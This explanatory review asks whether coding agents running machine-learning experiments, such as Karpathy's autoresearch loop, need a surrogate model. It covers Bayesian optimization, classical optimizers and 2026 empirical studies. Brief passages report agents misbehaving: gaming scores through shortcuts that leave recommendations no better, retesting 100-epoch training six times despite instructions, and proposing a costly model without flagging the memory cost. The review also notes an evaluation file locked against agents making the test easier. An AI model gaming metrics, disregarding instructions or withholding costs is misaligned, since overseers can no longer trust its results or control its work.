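# How far a coding agent can run machine-learning experiments on its own without a surrogate model

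## The experiment loop and what a surrogate model would add to it

A coding agent is a large language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. People now use such agents for machine-learning research. In the simplest setup, which we call the plain loop, the agent reads the results so far, edits the program that trains a model, runs a short experiment, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Nothing in this loop predicts how an edit will do before the agent tests it.

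Engineers and statisticians have long used another method, Bayesian optimization, when experiments are slow or expensive. They fit a quick-to-run statistical model, called a surrogate model, to the experiments they have already run. For any candidate not yet run, the surrogate predicts a score and gives an uncertainty, which is how far off that prediction is likely to be. A rule then uses both numbers to choose the next experiment.

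Whether a coding agent needs a surrogate model is still disputed, and most of the evidence dates from 2026. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the plain loop keeps track of and which of the older methods actually make predictions.

### How autoresearch works

Much of this work uses as its test bed the plain loop in Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project with three main files. In it, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model overnight on a single graphics processor. Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, cut the training code down from his earlier project, nanochat.

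The first, `prepare.py`, downloads the text, trains the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), feeds data to the model and computes the score. The agent may not change it. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a third party's walkthrough of the code, lists what this file fixes: sequences of 2,048 tokens, a vocabulary of 8,192, one particular slice of text for validation, about 21 million tokens of evaluation, and the time limit. According to the guide, the file is locked because an agent with access to the evaluation could "improve" its result by making the test easier.

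The second file, `train.py`, is the only one the agent edits. It holds the whole model, the optimizer that updates the model's weights, and the training loop. The agent can change any of this code, whether by adjusting a learning rate or by replacing a component of the network with one it writes. This freedom is the main difference between this set-up and ordinary tuning of settings.

The third file, `program.md`, contains instructions that a human writes in plain English. It specifies how to start a run, what the agent may edit, how to log results and when to keep a change. Karpathy's idea is that the human programs the research procedure instead of the model. The default instructions are deliberately minimal.

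Each experiment trains a fresh model for 300 seconds of wall-clock time, excluding start-up and compilation. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. Because the time is fixed and the number of training steps varies, an edit can win by making the model learn more from each token, or by making each step faster so that the model trains on more tokens. A smaller network may therefore beat a larger one that would have won with an hour to train. The learning-rate schedule also depends on elapsed time, so a run with a slow edit still completes its whole schedule. Karpathy acknowledges the drawback that results from different machines are not comparable, because a faster chip fits more training into the same five minutes.

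The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. At every token of the validation text the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss at that token is the negative logarithm of this probability. The evaluation code adds up the losses and divides by the amount of text:

```
val_bpb = (sum of losses, in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)
```

The factor ln 2 converts natural-log units into bits. Lower is better, and a score of 0.98 means the model needs an average of a little under one bit to encode each byte of unseen text. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the score comparable when the vocabulary changes, since a larger vocabulary gives fewer tokens that are each harder to guess. The tokenizer is fixed during a normal run, so this matters mostly to people who shrink the vocabulary to fit a smaller machine. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter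 Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.991 for Karpathy's starting program on their hardware. Improvements show up in the second and third decimal places, and disagreements over which method is better are often about the third and fourth.

Put together, the loop looks like this:

```
run train.py unchanged; incumbent = its val_bpb
repeat until a human stops the loop:
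    read the log and the current code
    edit train.py with one idea, and commit the edit
    run train.py for 300 seconds
    if the run crashed: fix a trivial bug and rerun,
                        or log "crash", reset, and move on
    append the result to the log
    if val_bpb < incumbent: keep the commit; incumbent = val_bpb
    otherwise:              reset to the previous commit
```

The incumbent is the best program found so far, and every new edit starts from it. An edit that only matches the incumbent's score counts as a failure. The agent kills any run that goes past ten minutes and treats it as a failure too. Under its instructions, the agent may go back to an older commit when it considers itself stuck, but should do so very rarely, if ever.

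The procedure is therefore hill climbing along a single path. Because the agent keeps an edit only if it beats the current best version, it can miss two edits that help together but hurt separately. It discards whichever one it tries first, and the pair survives only if the agent happens to combine them in one edit.

The human can write a subtler rule. The instructions in a version of *autoresearch* for Apple computers tell the agent to accept a score that is worse by less than 0.003 if training became more than 25% faster. They also tell it to weigh each improvement against the complexity of the code, so a gain of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty more lines of hacky code but is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. These rules apply only after a run has finished, so they don't help the agent decide which of several untried edits to test in the next five minutes.

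### What the agent has to go on

Information passes from one experiment to the next through the log, the commit history and the agent's own conversation. The log is a table with one row per experiment, giving the commit's identifier, val_bpb, peak memory use, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description of the idea. The commit history preserves the code of every edit that was kept, and the conversation contains what the agent has read, reasoned and done.

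The three differ in how much detail they hold. The log is outside version control, so it survives every reset and covers failures as well as successes. For a failure, however, it keeps little more than a score and a phrase such as "switch to GeLU activation", and the code is removed from the branch. The conversation may contain a fuller account of why something failed, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the early parts have to be dropped or summarised. To save space in the conversation, the default instructions send the training output to a file and have the agent extract only the lines for val_bpb and memory.

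The agent never computes a predicted val_bpb for an edit it has not run, an estimate of how wrong that prediction might be, or a score for ranking possible experiments. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds all three to autoresearch and describes the original as providing only the proposal and the evaluation.

The agent's choices are still informed. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about training neural networks, so its guess that a certain normalisation layer will stabilise training has some value before any experiment. The agent may well compare several ideas in its reasoning and drop the weaker ones, but it makes the comparison only in words. "This should help" gives no magnitude or margin of error, and nobody checks how often edits introduced with those words did help. If the agent were asked to rate each idea out of ten, that rating would be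 a value estimate, meaning an explicit figure, fixed before the run, for how useful the experiment would be. A value estimate doesn't have to come from a surrogate, and it may be a poor one. Several of the systems that researchers have built on top of the plain loop differ in where their value estimate comes from.

### What model-guided search does instead

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives the standard procedure, which in the notation used above comes to this:

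```
run a few starting candidates, often chosen at random
repeat until the budget runs out:
    fit the surrogate to every result so far
    for each candidate: predict a score and an uncertainty,
                        and combine them into one value
    run the candidate with the highest value, and record its score
return the best candidate found
```

The compute-heavy step, running the experiment, is the same as in the plain loop. Before each run, the surrogate is fitted to every past result, good or bad, and used to compare many candidates. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing candidates from selecting one. The acquisition function proposes by ranking the candidates, and a selection rule then chooses which one to run. In the plain loop, the agent uses its own judgement for both steps and normally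 runs whatever edit it writes.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It starts with a guess about the mean and spread of scores, called the prior, and a kernel, a function that gives the correlation between any two candidates' scores based on how similar the candidates are. The predicted mean for a candidate is the prior mean plus a correction. This correction is a weighted sum of how far past results were above or below the prior mean, with similar candidates generally getting more weight. The uncertainty is the prior spread minus what past results explain, so it is small near a tested candidate and rises towards the prior spread far from all of them.

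With one past result the calculation fits on a line. Write m for the prior mean, s for the prior spread (a standard deviation), y for the past score and ρ for the correlation between the old candidate and the new one:

```
mean = m + ρ (y − m)          uncertainty = s √(1 − ρ²)
```

In an invented but plausible example, m = 0.9900, s = 0.0069, and one earlier run scored 0.9800. A new candidate very similar to that run, with ρ = 0.9, gets a predicted mean of 0.9810 and an uncertainty of 0.0030. A candidate that barely resembles it, with ρ = 0.3, gets 0.9870 and 0.0066. The earlier run's good score moves the similar candidate's predicted mean most of the way to 0.9800, but leaves the other candidate's prediction near the prior.

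All of this requires a notion of similarity, which is hard to define when the agent can edit code freely. Two learning rates have an obvious distance between them, but a learning rate and a new attention mechanism don't. Frazier describes the method as best suited to problems with fewer than about 20 continuous dimensions, a simple region to search (typically a box with a lower and upper limit on each setting) and a budget of at most a few hundred evaluations. A night of autoresearch fits the last condition very well. It fits the others only if someone first reduces the program to a fixed list of named settings with allowed ranges, which gives up the freedom to rewrite the program. Yu and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. The language model names the adjustable quantities in `train.py`, a Gaussian process works over those, and the language model can add new ones when progress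 stalls. The surrogate's predictions still depend only on the quantities on the list.

### From prediction to choice: expected improvement

A prediction does not yet settle what to run. The rule that turns a mean and an uncertainty into a single number is the acquisition function, and the one in most common use is expected improvement. Let `f*` be the incumbent's score. If a run comes out at some lower score y, the improvement is `f*` − y. If it comes out higher, the improvement is zero, since the incumbent stays where it was. Expected improvement is the average of this quantity over all the scores the surrogate considers possible. Because a Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the score, the average has an exact formula, which *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) derives for minimisation by integrating the improvement against the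 normal density:

```
EI = (f* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z),     where z = (f* − μ) / σ
```

Here μ is the predicted mean and σ is the uncertainty. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which equals the predicted chance of beating the incumbent, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The first term is the predicted gain multiplied by the chance of any gain. The second term grows with the uncertainty. If a candidate's predicted mean equals the incumbent's score, the first term is zero and EI is about 0.4σ. When there is no uncertainty, EI is the predicted gain, or zero if the surrogate predicts a loss.

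Suppose the incumbent scores 0.9800 and there are two candidates. A is a small adjustment in a well-explored region, and the surrogate predicts a slight improvement with fairly high confidence. B is the close relative from the calculation above, and its predicted score is worse than the incumbent's.

| Candidate | Predicted mean μ | Uncertainty σ | z | Chance of beating 0.9800 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
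| A | 0.9795 | 0.0002 | 2.5 | 99% | 0.00050 |
| B | 0.9810 | 0.0030 | −0.33 | 37% | 0.00076 |

For A, the second term is close to zero, so EI is almost equal to the predicted gain of 0.0005. For B, the first term is about −0.00037 because the surrogate predicts a loss, but the second term is 0.00113. B's EI is therefore about 0.00076, which is higher than A's, so B runs first.

Running B first makes sense even though it will probably fail, because its potential gain is much larger. A gains 0.0005 on average, and even a lucky run is unlikely to gain more than about 0.0009. B succeeds more than one time in three, and when it does, the average gain is about 0.002, four times A's average. If B fails, the agent has lost five minutes and can still run A. If B scores 0.9770, the agent can drop A, because its predicted score of 0.9795 would no longer be an improvement. An agent that always picks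 the edit most likely to improve the score would choose A every time, and could spend a whole night making gains of that size.

If B fails with a score of, say, 0.9830, the plain loop resets the code and adds a row to the log. A loop with a Gaussian process also revises the predicted mean and uncertainty for every candidate that resembles B, and uses the revised values to choose the next experiment. An agent could learn the same thing from the log, and perhaps more if it understands why B failed. But it might miss the lesson, whereas the surrogate computes the revision after every result.

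Other acquisition functions strike the balance differently. Yu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound as their running example. It adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted reward, which here is val_bpb with its sign flipped. With a multiple of 1, this rule also picks B, but below about 0.54 it picks A. Ranking by predicted mean alone picks A whatever the uncertainties are, so a system can have a good predictive model and still never explore.

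The result in this example depends heavily on σ being right. A surrogate is calibrated when its stated uncertainties match how often, and how far, its predictions miss. If a prediction is normal, the true score should land within 1.96σ of the mean about 95 times in 100, which for B means between 0.9751 and 0.9869. If only 60 in 100 scores landed inside such ranges, the surrogate would be overconfident and would choose experiments less well. Halving B's uncertainty to 0.0015 lowers its EI to about 0.00023, less than half of A's. The order flips once B's σ drops below roughly 0.0023, so understating B's uncertainty by a quarter is enough to change which experiment runs next, even with both predicted means unchanged.

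The textbook formula also doesn't quite fit autoresearch, because it assumes experiments without noise. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) recounts that Jones and colleagues set out expected improvement (EI) in 1998 for experiments where running the same thing twice gives the same answer. In that setting, a tested candidate has zero uncertainty and zero EI. When training a neural network, however, a new random seed changes the score a little, an effect called seed noise here. A surrogate can allow for seed noise by leaving some uncertainty at tested points, but `f*` is then itself a noisy measurement and may be a lucky one. The keep-or-revert rule has the same weakness and no way to represent the noise.

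### What TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES learn

Most experimental comparisons set the agent against a few well-established search algorithms, called classical optimizers, that don't use a language model. They all keep an explicit numerical state that they update from past trials, and in these comparisons they all work in a fixed search space. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, extracted 14 settings from `train.py` for them to search, including network depth, batch size and several learning rates. The contents of the numerical state differ a good deal between algorithms.

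TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts past trials by score and splits them into a small good group and a larger remainder. It then fits a probability density over the settings to each group. To choose the next trial, it draws candidates from the good group's density and picks the one with the highest ratio of good density to remainder density. Under TPE's assumptions, this ranks candidates in the same order as expected improvement. The two densities can also be used to calculate the chance that a setting belongs to the good group, but TPE does not output a predicted val_bpb with an error bar.

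SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) comes closest to the textbook procedure. It learns to predict scores directly from settings with a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a somewhat different sample of the past trials. The average of the trees' predictions serves as the mean and their disagreement as the uncertainty, and an acquisition function such as expected improvement uses both to choose the next settings to try. Trees easily handle categorical settings, such as the pattern of short and long attention windows in `train.py`. However, nothing in the construction guarantees that the disagreement between trees is a calibrated measure of error.

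CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns where to sample by updating a multivariate normal distribution over the settings. The distribution has a mean (the current centre of the search), a step size (how widely to spread around it) and a covariance matrix (which settings to move together, and in what proportion). The algorithm draws a batch of candidates from this distribution, runs them, and ranks them by score. It then moves the mean towards the better candidates, stretches the covariance along directions that have led to better scores, and increases or decreases the step size. The update uses only the ranking, not the score values. The step size is usually written as σ, but it measures how widely the algorithm searches, not uncertainty about a score.

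CMA-ES is a classical method, but it has no surrogate. It uses a search distribution and does not predict scores. Papers in this area do not always distinguish classical methods from surrogate-based ones. Brunzema and colleagues, for example, sort methods in a table by whether they keep a calibrated surrogate, placing TPE with those that do and open-ended autoresearch agents with those that do not. This is fair for the agents but generous to TPE by the definition used here, since TPE gives only a ranking and a probability of being good.

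The distinction affects what we can learn from a contest between an agent and a classical optimizer. If SMAC beats a coding agent, the reason may be that SMAC predicts scores. CMA-ES doesn't predict scores, so if it beats the same agent, its advantage must come from something else, such as a numerical record of where good settings lie that every trial updates in the same way. A win for CMA-ES would therefore support the claim that agents keep poor track of their own results, but it wouldn't settle whether they need a calibrated model of value.

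### Three views of the plain loop

There are three views of the plain loop. The first is that it is enough, because a capable agent already knows so much about training neural networks that it needs only quick, reliable measurements to guide it. The second, which Yu and colleagues defend, is that the agent writes good candidates but cannot tell which of them deserve a compute-heavy run, so it needs a calibrated model of their value that learns from every result. The third is that the loop stalls because the code it has kept, the log and the growing conversation lead the agent back to variations on what it has already tried.

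## The case that the plain loop is enough

In March 2026 Karpathy described a two-day run of autoresearch. Some critics replied that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and training settings that large AI companies had used for years. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy called neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that looks for better network designs, "totally useless by comparison", because his loop had "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments" and using the internet.

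The case for the plain loop is that the agent already has a fair idea of which edits tend to work, whereas a classical optimizer has to learn everything from the scores. A second model fitted to a few dozen scores would therefore add little. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, calls the agent's reasoning in words "an implicit surrogate model" and argues that it draws on more information than TPE gets. TPE receives settings and scores, while the agent also reads the error messages of crashed runs and can trace which idea led to which. The agent can reason that features from a video model should suit a task about motion better than features from still images, before training on either.

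Supporters add that the agent can change parts of the program that nobody would have thought to list. They also defend the keep-or-revert rule, arguing that if most proposals are sensible, building on the best program so far is simple and uses few resources, and a more sophisticated rule would improve little.

### Twenty changes and a larger model

Karpathy let the agent work for two days on a small language model. It ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20 changes. He then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which cut its training time by 11%. This was measured by the "time to GPT-2" on nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which is how long eight H100 processors need to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch*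 (2026) gives the times as 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 hours after.

Two of the kept changes fixed omissions in nanochat. The code normalises the vectors that attention compares with one another, a step called QK-norm, but it had no multiplier to scale them afterwards, so attention spread too thinly over the text. The agent added one. The value embeddings, extra learned vectors that feed into the attention layers, had no regularisation, and the agent added that too. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) likens the findings to a senior engineer's code-review checklist, which seems fair, since both repairs are standard. But a fixed list of settings would have included them only if someone had already noticed the omissions.

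A change that won on the small model only through a lucky seed would have no reason to help a larger one. Because the gains transferred, at least some of the 20 changes are real, and short experiments on a small model can find improvements that survive an increase in size. We don't know how many are real, because the 11% is the combined effect of all 20, and three or four good changes could account for all of it.

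The starting recipe was respectable, since Karpathy had tuned it by hand. But this was one run, and nobody gave TPE, random search or a human researcher the same 700 experiments on the same code. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, lists the speed-up among anecdotal evidence that agents accelerate AI research. Further results point the same way but also lack a control. RepoPilot's automated summary of the nanochat repository shows two autoresearch entries on the leaderboard and a latest time of 1.65 hours, on 14 March 2026. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said on X that 37 overnight experiments on a company model had brought a 19% gain. Outsiders can't judge how well tuned the model already was.

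### Whether a cleverer acceptance rule helps

Because the plain loop rejects any edit that doesn't help on its own, it can get stuck at a local optimum. Simulated annealing is the classical remedy. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse candidate with probability exp(−loss / T), where loss is how much worse the candidate is and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Early on, the search can pass through worse programs to reach a better one, and later it behaves like hill climbing.

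In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Yitao Li (2026) argues that annealing assumes random proposals. A language model proposes from a narrow region of sensible, conventional configurations. If that region has only one peak, annealing has no valley to cross. If the proposals' scores differ little compared with the temperature T, annealing accepts nearly all of them and wanders.

To test this, Li ran a greedy agent (Claude Opus 4.6) three times on each of four tasks. The agent saw only training diagnostics. A separate validation score determined what was kept, and Li measured the test score once at the end.

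| Task | What the agent changed | Start | Greedy agent, mean of 3 runs | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | If-then rules | 0.860 | 0.959 | Annealing agent 0.941; decision tree 0.960 |
| STL-10 image recognition | 16 settings | 0.845 | 0.852 | Random search 0.855; SMAC 0.840 |
| Fine-tuning a small language model | 8 settings | 0.895 | 0.924 | TPE 0.922; random search 0.921 |
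| Predicting income from census data | 12 settings | 0.9297 | 0.9314 | CMA-ES 0.9317; TPE 0.9301 |

The first three scores are accuracies, and the fourth is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect. On the last three tasks, the agent needed about 8 to 13 evaluations per run, while the classical methods needed 20 to 50.

Li tested the most alternatives on the census task. Annealing averaged 0.9313 but used about 28 evaluations, compared with 13 for greedy. Three agents working in parallel, each told to search a different region, also reached 0.9313, using 33 evaluations. Li also tried adding a second model, OpenAI's Codex. The score was 0.9312 when Codex advised the first model, which had to adopt at least part of its suggestions, and 0.9306 when Codex made all the decisions. OPRO-lite, which removed the agent's tools and showed a language model only the ten best past configurations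 and their scores, reached 0.9303.

Li estimates that three runs per method can't detect differences smaller than about 0.005. All six census variants lie within 0.0011 of one another, so the additions to the plain loop brought no detectable benefit there, and annealing and parallel search used at least twice as many evaluations. On the cancer task, greedy leads annealing by 0.018, which is two cases in a test set of 114. The annealing was also very permissive. Li set the temperature to accept a one-case loss 85% of the time in round one and cooled it by 30% a round, so round five would still accept such a loss about half the time. The runs averaged fewer than seven rounds. A colder schedule might have done better.

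The agent started from simple configurations that nobody had tuned hard, and on every task most of the gain came in the first round. Apart from the cancer rules, the agent changed only settings.

For the dispute about surrogates, though, the main limitation is that none of the alternative agents predicts the scores of several untested candidates to decide which to run. They change who proposes candidates, or what happens to a candidate after it is scored. Li's results are decent evidence that the plain loop's acceptance rule is good enough, but they don't show whether the loop would gain from choosing its experiments better.

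### What the agent's knowledge is worth

Li's STL-10 runs show one clear benefit of knowing the field. In 60% of random search's trials and 33% of SMAC's, the settings clashed so badly that accuracy on the ten-class task ended below 0.15. None of the agent's roughly 25 trials failed like that. Two of its three runs also arrived at the same 16 settings, which would be very unlikely if the proposals were close to random.

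The census task suggests that reading diagnostics also helps. About three-quarters of the people in the data belong to one income class. The agent inferred this from the validation results and set the weight for the rarer class between 3 and 4. OPRO-lite was given only configurations and scores, and it left the weight near 1 in all three runs. But the agent's knowledge can also narrow its search. CMA-ES found an odd combination that no agent tried, deeper trees with almost none of one kind of regularisation, and finished slightly ahead of the greedy average. Li also acknowledges that the agent may be recalling good configurations for well-known datasets.

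Xiaoyi Li studied far more experiments. For 27 days two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose experiments to run on up to 16 H100 processors. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam video. The agents filled in a configuration file rather than editing code freely. They chose from six pretrained feature extractors, five kinds of network for combining frames over time, and further options for pooling, loss and training. These options allow 108,000 combinations, not counting the continuous settings. An automatic sweep added variants of promising configurations, and 10,469 experiments ran to completion.

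Much of the campaign's apparent progress came from human debugging. For most of the 27 days the evaluation loaded the wrong data split, which spoiled 8,730 experiments, and the code silently ignored the loss function and the pooling method that the agents had specified. The best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 as four such bugs disappeared. Li therefore measures the rate of improvement only on the 3,003 experiments that ran after the last fix, using this curve:

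```
best score after N experiments ≈ a − b × N^(−c)
```

Here a is the ceiling, and b × N^(−c) is the gap remaining after N experiments. To halve the gap, the search needs 2^(1/c) times as many experiments. For the agents, Li measured c = 0.11, which gives a factor of about 545. At that rate, a search that has used 50 experiments would need a total of about 27,000 to halve its remaining gap.

| Search | Source of its configurations | Best after 50 | After 100 | After 500 | c | Factor to halve the gap |
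|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they ran | Their own proposals | 0.9852 | 0.9852 | 0.9901 | 0.11 | 545 |
| Random order | The agents' 3,003 | 0.9876 | 0.9897 | 0.9944 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| TPE | The agents' 3,003 | 0.9874 | 0.9910 | 0.9949 | 1.12 | 1.9 |
| Random search | The whole menu | 0.9648 | 0.9751 | – | 0.77 | 2.5 |

The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect. They are higher than the 0.9245 that Li gives for the campaign's best configuration, so they are useful only for comparing rows. The fitted curve also needs some caution, because it puts the agents' ceiling at 0.994, yet TPE reached 0.9949 by choosing among configurations that the agents had run.

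TPE and a random shuffle of the agents' own experiments had an unfair advantage over the agents they beat, because either could pick as its tenth experiment a configuration that the agents thought of only after two thousand others. The agents, in turn, had a head start on random search over the whole menu, which started from nothing. Their "first 50" experiments came after more than 7,000 earlier ones on the same task, by which time they had settled on the best feature extractor. TPE never searched the whole menu by training new configurations, so the study cannot show whether an agent or TPE searches better from the same start. Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark of nine methods tests this more directly.

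Architecture explains 94% of the variation in scores, from which Li concludes that the agents do genuine architecture search. The figure seems to reflect the options the agents were given more than the agents themselves. The choice of feature extractor dominates, and any method that tried them all would see something similar. When Li trained 31 random configurations on a second dataset, with no agent involved, architecture still explained 75%. The agents went beyond the options a human had listed only once, when they proposed joining three extractors together, and the best of those fifty-odd variants came tenth. The study covers a single campaign and has no hand-tuned baseline.

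### Changes that no list contains

The most detailed evidence on agents that edit code freely comes from *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes is more elaborate than the plain loop, but has no surrogate model. Five or ten copies of Claude Opus 4.7 work in parallel, each with its own speciality, such as architecture or the optimizer, and all of them read a shared log of past trials. An agent may also restart from an older version of the code. The tool for submitting trials prompts the agent for an expected change in score, which is a value estimate, but it checks only syntax and size before running the trial.

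The system worked on three public benchmarks, with one main run on each, and no human intervened during the search.

| Benchmark | Score | Start | End | Change | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time in seconds | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

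The smallest percentage improvement is probably the most impressive. Parameter Golf is a public OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, with ten minutes of training on eight H100s. The agents started from the code behind a leading public entry. Earlier entrants had already lowered the score from 1.2244, for OpenAI's naive reference, to 1.0810, and the agents lowered it further by about 6% of that reduction. Several of their changes added new mechanisms to the program: a gate on the output of each attention head, a rescaling of layers that the model runs through repeatedly, and an extra loss term that applies only while the model adapts during evaluation. The first version with the extra loss term was 2,056 bytes over the size limit, and nine trials later an agent had brought it within the limit. One weakness is that Ning and colleagues took the starting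 score from the public leaderboard and did not measure it again on their own machines.

The 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 is easier to explain. The task is to train a 12-layer language model within 90 minutes on eight H100s. In the seventh trial, the agents traced a slowdown to the attention code, which ran some layers through a routine that was inefficient on that hardware. Moving every layer to a faster routine raised the CORE score only from 0.1618 to 0.1695. The agents then used the time saved to train on more data, raising the target ratio of data to model size from 12 to 100 and then 130, and the score reached 0.2241. A new bias term added the last 0.0003. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from raising one number, though the agents first had to diagnose the slowdown and edit the program. The tenfold increase in that ratio suggests that the starting recipe, the unmodified public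 code, left much of its 90 minutes unused.

The aim of CIFAR-10 Airbench96 is to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible, and the baseline was a published recipe built for that purpose. The agents skipped most of the validation checks that served only for logging, cut the run from 45 to 42 epochs, raised the learning rate and shortened the warm-up. These were all tuning changes; architecture changes usually missed the accuracy target. The final recipe averages 96.008% over ten seeds. That is less than one image above the target on a test set of 10,000, so a new set of seeds could well average below 96%.

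### How far one agent gets alone

Ning and colleagues also ran three control versions on Parameter Golf, each once and for 200 trials. The control closest to the plain loop, a single general-purpose agent with a log, lowered the score from 1.0810 to 1.0754. The ten specialists were at 1.0731 at the same point, so the single agent achieved about 70% of their gain. It also wasted more trials. Of its 200 submissions, 35 were variations on one idea, and 32 of those crashed before training began. Ten identical agents sharing a log scored between the two, at 1.0745.

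Removing the log hurt results more than removing the specialists. Without it, ten specialists found three improvements in 200 trials instead of 16, and finished at 1.0774 after 125 consecutive trials without progress. They exceeded the evaluation time limit on 61.5% of trials instead of 19%, because they had no record of how close the current best program already was to it. Each version was run only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. The gap between three improvements and 16 is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that agents learn from their accumulated results.

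A production setting was harder for the lone agent. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two systems. The first system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books people buy one after the other are close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors, and the baseline had taken four engineer-weeks to tune.

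| Stage | Best Recall@6 | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, limited to settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, rewriting the whole training script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With a second agent that repairs code before each run | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With a third agent that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% | 1.82 |

Two of these steps support the case for the plain loop. An agent with a restricted set of options could not match the engineers, but an agent free to rewrite the script beat them by 10%. Running more experiments did not improve that result. The two additional agents are language models that make no numerical predictions, so the final result shows that a loop can make substantial progress without a surrogate, though not that the plain loop is enough.

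The stages ran one after another, so accumulated experiments may explain part of the rise, as Chandran and colleagues concede. The 6.90% also comes from the best of eleven evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the baseline.

The largest gain that the team credits to a single suggestion came when the third agent advised that the input data was the problem. The coding agent had spent five experiments recombining the same compressed features. It then built descriptions of each book from the books bought alongside it, and Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. These gains came from new mechanisms, including new inputs and a different training objective.

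The agent's most striking contribution was to extend coverage, which had little to do with the score. The baseline covered only the 17% of books that had a record of joint purchases. While working on an unrelated loss function, the agent noticed the gap and wrote a fallback that places the remaining books by their text alone, which raised coverage 5.8-fold in one experiment. Nobody had asked for this, and an optimizer working through a list of settings could not have done it. The agent could see the problem only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

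The second Amazon system groups books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its experiments took under an hour each. A single agent raised the main score from the baseline's 0.348 to 0.691. The baseline had taken two or three days to set up. Part of the gain came from using more codes, which makes the clusters finer. Chandran and colleagues later found that this raises the score trivially and leaves many clusters with a single book, and they had to add rules against it. The best result, 0.735, came only after a human told the agent to combine data on customers' behaviour with data on the books' content. In 15 runs, the system never met all three of the team's criteria for a usable hierarchy at once.

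The loop never learned some things. For example, the instructions said that training for 100 epochs causes overfitting and told the agent not to test it again. The agent tested it anyway at least six times, each time reasoning that the circumstances had changed.

Neither Amazon score has yet been checked against customer behavior. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Ma et al., 2026) reports such a check for another recommender system. Its agents completed more than 40 training runs on a model already in production and improved its ranking score by about 20%. User satisfaction in live traffic then rose by 3.77%. The agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without improving the recommendations.

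The company Prime Intellect saw a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in about 10,000 autonomous runs on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Agents were very good at testing many settings and combining known methods. They struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. One agent, Codex, could spend hours on the same few settings.

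An experiment on Amazon's system cost about 760 times as much as one in Karpathy's overnight runs, so a poor choice wasted far more. Yet the agent treated a 15-hour run on several processors the same as a half-hour test. It once proposed a model that needed far more memory than the baseline without mentioning this, and the likely gain did not justify the extra memory. Chandran and colleagues attribute this behavior to the agent having no estimate of how much it would learn from an experiment relative to its cost, and they list cost-aware planning as an open problem.

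## The case that the loop needs a calibrated model of value

Amazon's agent proposed a 15-hour run as readily as a half-hour test because it had no estimate of the value of either. Yu and colleagues consider this the general weakness of coding agents, even those that write good code.

Yu and colleagues contrast autoresearch with mathematics and programming, where a model can write a hundred attempts and a proof checker or a set of unit tests can pick out the correct ones with little compute. In autoresearch the only check is a training run, which takes much more compute, so the agent has to choose which programs to run before it can check them. The LLM could guide that choice in two ways. One is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a program's text, but a high likelihood only shows that the program resembles the model's training data. The other is self-assessment, where the model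 rates its own idea. Yu and colleagues think both are unreliable, especially for programs unlike anything in the training data, and a large gain may well need such a program.

They argue that keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because without a surrogate it remains "a narrative memory rather than a searchable value landscape". An agent can look up the result of edit 140, but the log doesn't give it an estimate for edit 201, which it hasn't run yet. Yu and colleagues ran such a loop for 875 experiments and instructed the agent to reflect on the whole log, but roughly the last 500 experiments went mostly into fine adjustments around one design.

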